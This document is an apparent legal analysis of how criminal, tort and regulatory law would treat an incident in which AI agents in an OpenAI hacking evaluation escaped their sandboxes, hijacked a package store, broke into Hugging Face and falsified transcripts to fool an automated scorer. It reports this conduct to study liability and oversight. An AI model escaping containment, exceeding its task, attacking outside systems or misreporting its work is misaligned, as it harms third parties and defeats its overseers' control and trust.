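National laws can go further than either text. In Germany, intention generally includes *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a possible result and accepting it. This is enough for the offence of gaining access to specially protected data. A manager who foresaw that agents might break into other companies' systems and accepted this could therefore be guilty without wanting it or being sure it would happen. A German authority could then fine the company if the manager's offence breached the company's duties or enriched it.

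That is probably the easiest mental element to prove in any of these systems. But German law distinguishes it from conscious negligence, in which a person sees the risk of harm but trusts that it will not occur. OpenAI's repairs before it restarted the July tests suggest negligence, while the speed of the restart suggests otherwise. The outcome would depend on what the responsible managers thought, which the published evidence does not establish.

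### The UN convention

The United Nations adopted its Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. The treaty opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Article 18 requires countries to make companies liable for "participation" in the treaty's offences. This liability can be criminal, civil or administrative.

This wording is looser than the Budapest Convention's because it does not require that the offence benefit the company, or that a leading person commit it or fail to prevent it. A country could therefore design a broad test of corporate fault. But the UN treaty has no separate rule on lack of supervision, and its offence of illegal access also requires intention. A company can't participate in an offence that nobody has committed, so the treaty does not oblige countries to punish an unintended intrusion by an agent.

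The table gives the probable result when no employee knew of or intended the intrusion. No court in any of these legal systems is known to have ruled on such a case.

| Jurisdiction or treaty | Mental element | Test for corporate fault | Probable result | Tested in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Section 1: intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised. Sections 3 and 3ZA: knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intention or recklessness as to the impairment or serious damage | Offence by a directing mind or, where the wider rule applies, a senior manager | No offence | No |
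| Australia | Access: intention and knowledge. Impairment: knowledge that the modification is unauthorised, and recklessness as to the impairment | Authorisation or permission by the board or a senior manager, or through corporate culture | Conviction unlikely, but possible through corporate culture | No; police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach by November 2026 |
| Germany | Intention, including acceptance of a foreseen possibility | Administrative fine if a manager's offence breaches the company's duties or enriches it | No offence unless a manager accepted the risk of a break-in | No |
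| Budapest Convention, Article 12 | Intention | Offence by a leading person, or by a natural person whom a leading person failed to supervise; for the company's benefit | No duty on countries to impose liability | No |
| Directive 2013/40/EU, Article 10 | Intention | Nearly the same, but refers to "a person" under the company's authority | No duty on countries to impose liability | No |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 18 | Intention | Participation in an offence; countries choose the details | No duty on countries to impose liability | No |

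## Who is liable for the damage, and how would pending bills change that?

In the United States, a company damaged by an AI agent's break-in can already sue the agent's developer or operator. Its best claim is probably negligence, because it would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. It would still have to prove carelessness, but the field has few settled standards and most of the evidence would come from the defendant's own records. Two bills that Congress has not passed would change the law. One, which two senators announced in October 2026, would extend the hacking law to careless companies. The other, which is older, would treat AI systems as products.

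### Suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Section 1030(g) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The victim must also show one of the harms that can make the crime more serious, usually a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Damage to ten or more computers alone isn't enough for a civil suit.

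Hugging Face would easily pass the $5,000 threshold, but some other victims would not. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A small website whose owner spends an afternoon replacing a leaked key would probably have no claim. A plaintiff that relies on the $5,000 loss can recover only economic damages, and lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service. Hugging Face could therefore claim the cost of its forensic specialists and rebuilt machines, but probably not the revenue it lost from customers who left because they no longer trusted it.

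The main obstacle to a civil claim is proving intentional access, the same problem that would defeat a prosecution. The plaintiff has to prove it because a civil claim requires a violation of the Act. The lower standard of proof helps little when there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the access.

A plaintiff can't avoid this problem by claiming that the agent was negligently designed. The last sentence of section 1030(g), added in 2001, bars claims under the Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. If a company sells a booking agent that guesses passwords because its engineers never trained it to stop at a login page, the airline would have to sue over that careless design under state law.

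### When the victim doesn't sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said his company won't take legal action for now. But he did want some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. The CFAA gives victims two years from the act or from discovering the damage to sue, so the company could still do so until about July 2028.

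A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder told *WIRED* it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. The complaint relies on California's hacking law, the CDAFA, which also covers a person who knowingly and without permission causes access to a computer. Launching an agent probably counts as causing access.

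LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove its case. If OpenAI says that its staff did not know about the access, it is disputing the word "knowingly" rather than blaming the AI. LASST can cite the agents' earlier escapes in response. Its complaint dates their takeover of Artifactory, the package store connected to the sandboxes, to 26 June, nine days before OpenAI took the store offline. But even if OpenAI knew that the agents had left their sandboxes, it may not have known that they had entered Hugging Face.

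LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue. The CDAFA gives a damages claim only to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a person who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice seek an injunction. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", could argue that a group like LASST explains AI incidents anyway.

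### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

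*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose sealing off the package store would have cost $200,000, and leaving it connected created a one-in-ten chance of a break-in that would cause $5 million in damage. The expected loss is $500,000, so a careful company would have sealed it off.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that developers themselves can't verify whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals they intend, and that the defendant holds the relevant evidence. The plaintiff would also need to identify monitoring that was practicable and would have caught the intrusion. Arguing that someone should have watched every agent would not be enough. Chris Painter, president of METR, told senators that agents often act too fast and in too great a volume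 for detailed human supervision, as Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

If the claim survives an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can gather evidence by demanding internal documents and questioning employees under oath. Juries may also infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), if such accidents don't normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. But the inference would fail if the developer convinced the court that agents sometimes escape from careful companies too.

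Weil thought it unclear whether OpenAI had acted unreasonably, given what it knew at the time. He wrote this within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, about a month before its technical report described the earlier escapes and the quick restart of the tests. In light of that report, his view seems too generous to OpenAI. Hugging Face could now argue, with good evidence, that OpenAI should have kept the tests paused or cut off the store's internet access until it understood how the agents were getting out.

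Hugging Face might still lose because its losses may count as purely financial. Under the "economic loss rule", courts in many states reject negligence claims for such losses where the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost income after a large gas leak. Hugging Face could argue that the altered repository and compromised machines were damaged property, but a court might treat the cost of cleaning them up as a purely financial loss.

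### Product liability

The manufacturer of a defective product can be liable even to bystanders who never bought it. Courts long doubted that software was a product, but that is changing. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. If a customer's AI booking agent broke into an airline's staff portal, the airline could bring a similar claim against the company that sold the agent.

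A product liability claim would be difficult for Hugging Face because this liability generally applies to things a company sells or distributes. OpenAI was testing its agents internally, and most of them ran on a model it did not intend to release. The economic loss rule also usually limits these claims.

A contract may also decide who ultimately pays. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An airline that has not agreed to those terms can still sue the provider. But if it sues the booking company instead, the terms may prevent the booking company from recovering what it pays from the provider.

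### Why an agent isn't an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired, trained and instructed them. This doctrine, *respondeat superior*, attributes an employee's wrong to the employer, so it applies only if the employee committed one. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, so it can't commit a wrong for the doctrine to attribute.

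Dickinson Wright thinks that agency law still works against companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't claim that its agent went off on a "frolic of its own". Losing that defence doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong, just as a driver isn't liable for every crash because the car is her instrument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which the firm also cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that a chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but it based the airline's liability on ordinary negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

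Weil considers what would happen if the law did give AI systems duties. He compares a developer to a nightclub, which is liable when its bouncer is too rough at the door because the bouncer is doing his job. By that comparison, OpenAI would probably be liable for the July attack, since its agents were doing the job they had been given. But a developer would probably escape liability if its model were pursuing an unintended goal acquired in training. That would be perverse, because a model with its own aims is likely to be more dangerous than one that cheats on a test. A rule for AI developers would work better if it didn't depend on what the agent was trying to do.

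### The keeper of a tiger

Weil argues that developers of the most capable AI models should be strictly liable for the damage their models cause. The law already treats some dangerous activities this way. A person who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Blasting and crop dusting also carry strict liability, because they remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. OpenAI had written rules against this kind of conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment, but the agents still broke out. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove what reasonable care required. Because the developer would pay for the damage, it would have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it.

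Some disasters would cost more than any developer could pay. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. The requirement would start when they use a model internally, or even earlier, because the July attack involved no public release. For risks too large to insure, he wants courts to consider punitive damages in proportion to the disaster the company risked, even if the actual harm was small. This would face a constitutional difficulty, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm. An award based on a catastrophe that didn't happen could easily exceed that ratio.

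Bills in Rhode Island and New York follow part of Weil's approach. They would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

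Others would hold a developer liable only if it was at fault. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people would prefer to ask whether the company was negligent or whether the harm was an "unavoidable accident" that nobody could have foreseen. It seems unfair to treat a company that took every sensible precaution like one that took none, but supporters of strict liability can reply that the careful company will have fewer accidents to pay for. The comparison with tigers is imperfect, because strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally covers physical harm and excludes activities in common use, while most agents book trips or edit files without hurting anyone.

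Dogs may be a better comparison for ordinary agents. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if she knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. Courts or legislatures could likewise impose strict liability on a developer that has already seen a model attack outside systems, and require proof of negligence in other cases. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor, expects foreseeability to become easier to prove "now that it's begun to happen" (The Straits Times). As incidents accumulate, negligence and strict liability will more often produce the same result, but they will still differ when a developer took every reasonable precaution and lost control of its agents anyway.

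### The FTC and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Roll Call reports that Ohm named the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices as one basis for holding AI companies accountable. A company that overstates how safe its agent is may be deceiving customers. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that poor data security can be unfair. The Hugging Face incident is a less obvious case of unfairness because the agents accessed very little customer content.

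According to Bot Mutiny, news organisations reported on 30 September that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The agency can compel companies to hand over unpublished documents. Johnson mentions possible fines, but the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair practices. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to change its practices, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

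States have their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. According to Dickinson Wright, the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Florida's and California's cases could change how OpenAI works even if Hugging Face never claims damages.

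### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk describes three main provisions:

- *Operators.* Parts of the CFAA would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- *Developers.* A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's hacking capabilities.
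- *Attorneys general.* The US attorney general and their state counterparts could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the CFAA.

The bill appears to replace the CFAA's requirement of intentional access with a knowledge requirement that is much easier to prove, because an operator nearly always knows that it is running an agent, and a developer usually knows roughly what its agent can do.

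The operator offence is hard to interpret because its wording seems to describe the agent as reckless. The table shows how much would depend on whose recklessness counts.

| Who must be reckless? | What the prosecutor would have to prove | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The operator saw a substantial and unjustified risk of hacking damage and ran the agent anyway | Arguable: OpenAI had seen agents escape, but made repairs before restarting |
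| The agent, as if it were a person | The agent carried on despite signs that it had no permission | Probably satisfied: some agents wrote that they were exceeding their task, and continued |

A court would probably require recklessness by the operator rather than by the agent. Software has no state of mind in law, and judges read unclear criminal statutes narrowly. Hawley has written that his legislation would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. If the agent's recklessness were enough, a careful operator could be guilty of a crime because of a malfunction it had no reason to expect.

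The developer offence sets a lower bar than any of the CFAA's access offences. In the usual legal sense, a person has "reason to know" a fact if a reasonable person would infer it from the information they have, even if they didn't infer it themselves. OpenAI would clearly meet this test, since it was running ExploitGym to measure those capabilities.

The outcome of a trial would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. A prosecutor would say that OpenAI ran the test without safeguards that its own later experiments showed to be effective, and that the package store stayed connected to the internet even after agents had misused it. OpenAI would answer that it can't measure a model's full abilities with the filters on, that the sandboxes and repairs were safeguards, and that the agents finally escaped through a flaw that nobody at the company knew about. A conviction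 would be far from certain, but the court would at least examine how carefully OpenAI ran the test.

This standard is close to negligence. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time", but the Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from proper conduct even for criminal negligence. If an ordinary failure to provide reasonable safeguards were enough under the bill, an executive could go to prison for a mistake that would usually lead only to a civil claim. Congress could avoid this by requiring recklessness for the criminal offence and keeping "reason to know" for civil liability. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the new offences could not apply to the July attack.

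Giving state attorneys general this power would matter most when a victim decides not to sue, as Hugging Face did. A state could also act when the Justice Department chose not to. But an injunction can prevent further attacks only if officials learn of the first one in time, and neither officials nor the public knew about OpenAI's earlier escapes when the company restarted the tests on 7 July.

Section 1030(g) currently excludes civil claims for negligent design of software, and failing to build safeguards into an agent looks very much like negligent design. Unless the bill overrides or amends that exclusion, developers will argue that it still protects them.

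### Objections to the bill

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that changing the CFAA might not help because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". A special rule for AI agents could become outdated, and it would treat their developers differently from a company whose conventional scanning software caused the same damage. Hawley says existing hacking laws should apply to AI companies, but the bill goes beyond existing law by dropping the requirement of intentional access. Congress could write a neutral rule against recklessly releasing any software that breaks into computers, but that might worry people who make legitimate security tools.

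RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that the person who commits a crime should answer for it. It compares the proposal to making a carmaker liable when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The comparison makes sense when a criminal misuses an agent, but no criminal was directing OpenAI's agents in July. Hawley answers that agents are products and that their makers should follow the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". The objection still has some force because the developer offence, as MeriTalk describes it, isn't limited to accidents, so a developer with weak safeguards might also be liable for what a criminal did with its agent.

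The bill could also discourage security testing. What a developer learns about an agent's hacking capabilities by testing it can later count against the developer. A rival that never tests could claim ignorance, although published results for similar models might give it reason to know. The phrase "reasonable safeguards" should protect a company that switches off a model's filters inside a well-sealed environment, but engineers may not want to rely on a jury to decide whether the environment was sealed well enough. An explicit exception for contained tests would give them more certainty.

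RedState is more concerned about AI development in general, warning that heavy liability would have a "chilling effect" while the United States competes with China. Several Republican senators stressed that competition at the hearing on 30 September. At the same hearing, Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models. Neither side offered much evidence of how large these effects would be.

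### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, had already proposed a purely civil approach a year earlier. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. In Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asks why AI should be treated differently from a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would make a developer liable in four situations:

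- it failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed, however careful the developer had been.

A plaintiff who claims a design defect would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the risk. In the booking example, the airline might show that the agent could have been designed to stop and ask its user at any login page it had no password for. If an agent didn't comply with an applicable safety law, the bill would treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. Compliance would count in the developer's favour, but the developer could still lose.

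An operator (a "deployer" in the bill) would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, which would protect people harmed by agents that obscure foreign companies developed. Developers could not unreasonably limit their own liability in contracts with operators, so terms that make the customer "solely responsible" might be unenforceable.

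The bill would do little for Hugging Face. The bill's design and strict liability rules apply to a product at the time of sale or distribution, but OpenAI was running an internal test. It is also unclear whether a company can sue. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but its list of who may bring a case includes only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill would cover harm that occurred before its enactment, as long as the suit begins afterwards.

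*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill's advantage over the AI Agent Accountability Act is that it uses legal tests courts already apply to other products, and nobody would go to prison for failing them. But it is aimed at AI systems that reach the public, while the worst incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own testing.

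Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as introduced too. There was no public sign of a committee vote on either bill by December 2026. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

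## Which enacted laws already require human control?

Few enacted laws require a company to be able to stop an AI agent. The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but it covers only high-risk uses and doesn't apply until December 2027. South Korea already has a shorter rule in force. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover the most powerful models regardless of use, but they mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A California official has said that even the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's reporting threshold.

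### Article 14, item by item

The EU AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and the operator its "deployer". Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". For example, a recruitment agency might use an agent that reads job applications, emails candidates with questions, ranks them and rejects the weakest.

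The recruiters must be able to understand what the agent can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour. Seeing the final ranking is probably not enough, because the recruiters would need a record of the agent's steps to discover, for example, that it had looked up candidates on social media.

*Resisting over-reliance.* The Act requires that the recruiters be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, its term for people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends. The experiment with radiologists suggests that awareness may not help much.

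The recruiters must be able to interpret the agent's results correctly, using whatever tools are available. If the agent scores a candidate 62 out of 100, they need to know what the score measures and how much a five-point difference means.

The recruiters must be able to decide not to use the agent in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is easy when the output is a recommendation, but if the agent has already emailed a rejection, the agency can only apologise and invite the candidate back. The provider may therefore have to make the agent wait for approval before any irreversible step.

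The recruiters must be able to intervene, or to halt the agent "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because it could have scheduled emails for later or started other agents that still have the password to the agency's mailbox. The Act leaves engineers to work out what a safe state would be.

A person on the loop may be enough to satisfy Article 14, which does not usually require a human in the loop who approves each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising someone from camera footage, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before the operator acts on it. That rule has its own exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Oversight must also match the system's autonomy, so a provider that gives its agent more freedom has to provide stronger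 means of control.

### When the operator must step in

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's duties. The recruitment agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Ofqual's advisory group lacked such authority over the exam-grading algorithm. The agency must also keep any system-generated logs it controls for at least six months.

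Under Article 26, the agency must monitor the agent while it runs. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Article 14, by contrast, only requires that somebody can stop the system.

### Which agents, and from when

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose. Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

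These duties were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 and the operator's duties in Article 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

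A general-purpose agent may therefore be high-risk for one use and not for another. Booking flights is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not apply to the travel-booking agent, even though it spends people's money. If a recruitment agency repurposes the same agent to screen candidates, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then have to comply with Article 14 itself, although it knows far less about the model than the company that trained it.

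Article 14 would not have applied to OpenAI's test in July 2026 even without the delay. Measuring how well a model can hack is not a listed use, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an escape does not count as such testing because the term means a planned trial outside the laboratory.

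The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to some agents. Since 2018, its Article 22 has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where a company may make such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand that a human intervene. A rejected job applicant might use this right. It would not help an airline whose portal an agent has broken into, because the rule protects individuals from decisions about them.

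### The model inside the agent

The Act covers general-purpose agents more directly through its rules on the models they run on. *Article 55* has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a wide scale. The European Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, although it is reviewing the threshold.

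These developers must test their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. OpenAI's July test evaluated dangerous capabilities, which is the kind of testing the law calls for. The duty to mitigate risks includes risks from developing the model, so a developer can't treat testing as harmless just because the law requires it.

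Article 55 doesn't mention a stop button or a human overseer. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply, gives more detail. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Developers that don't follow the code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

The Code requires developers to assess every such model for four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If the developer finds any of the risks unacceptable, it must take further measures until they are acceptable.

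This comes close to a duty of human control, but it leaves the method to the developer. One company might rely on a sealed test environment, and another on monitoring or training the model to accept shutdown. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers models, not the AI systems built on them. A developer should consider how others are likely to use its model, but the Code does not require a booking company to give its customers an off-switch.

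Whether Article 55 covered the July attack depends on which model an agent was running. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that some internal uses still count, such as when the company needs the model to provide a service to others. Running a model to measure its hacking skills doesn't fit that description well.

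The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to the public. If OpenAI had placed it on the EU market, Article 55 applied to it, and an intrusion it took part in was arguably a serious incident. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, or two if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by about 25 July. A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Those authorities may or may not have included the AI Office.

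### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Unlike the EU's definition, California's has no exception for models still in research. The act binds the companies that train the models, so if a booking agent runs on a frontier model, the duties fall on the model's developer, not the booking company.

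The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. It has to cover several matters related to human control:

- whether safeguards are adequate before the company releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
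- how the company identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them;
- how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

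SB 53 doesn't specify what safeguards a framework must contain, so a company could comply with a vague sentence about shutting models down. But a large developer must also follow the framework it publishes. If it promises to halt any test in which an agent reaches the internet, it is legally required to do so, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

California has twice considered going further. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a kill switch and undergo annual audits, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An early version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not require this disclosure.

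There is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because regulating too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them for the government to check. This approach depends on the government receiving information when something goes wrong.

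### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very serious incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
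- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's agents did the last two things, attacking another company without meaningful human supervision and escaping their sandboxes. The definition does not require proof that a person intended the attack, as a prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would. But a developer does not have to report every event of this kind, only a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms.

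| Critical safety incident | What happened in July | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), or changing or stealing them, with death or bodily injury as a result | No sign that anyone took or changed the weights; nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no sign of losses near $1 billion | No |
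| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified records of their work and attacked another company | Arguable |

The financial threshold is 200,000 times the $5,000 loss that usually lets a victim sue under the CFAA. A break-in could therefore ruin a medium-sized company without being reportable on that ground.

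The evidence for the fourth ground, deception, has become stronger since July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought that the agents might just have used every available means to solve their task, and noted that outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In August, the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified some of their transcripts to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI could reply that the scorer never read the transcripts, so there was no monitoring to subvert. But the statute covers a model that uses deception to subvert monitoring, and doesn't expressly require the deception to work.

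The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth ground, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour that ground covers. ExploitGym was not designed to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply. KQED therefore went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

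The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that making a model more capable usually increases the possible harm, and that an intrusion with no injuries and limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. Later evidence makes the danger look greater. If the agents' proposed change to Hugging Face's source code had reached the live service, the damage could have spread to the many developers who rely on the site. But the change did not reach the live service, and OpenAI could also say that its ordinary product safeguards prevent nearly all such attacks.

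The model must also use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. The falsified entries were small experiments, while the agents did the serious damage with stolen credentials and software flaws. A court might treat all of this as one course of conduct, but it could also find that the deception itself showed little about catastrophic risk. The intrusion was therefore probably not reportable, though this is less certain than it seemed in July.

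State officials reached the same conclusion with less evidence, before the investigators had published their findings on the falsified transcripts. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Anthropic's three intrusions look even less likely to qualify, because its models reportedly believed they were in a simulation and there is no public evidence that they deceived the company.

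### What a report would have revealed

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

If the July intrusion had qualified, the deadline would have depended on which event counted as the incident. OpenAI learned of its agents' role at Hugging Face on 20 July, which would have made the report due on 4 August. But if the agents' earlier behaviour inside OpenAI had been enough to count, the reporting period could have started with the security alert of 27 June, making the report due on 12 July, while the attack was still under way.

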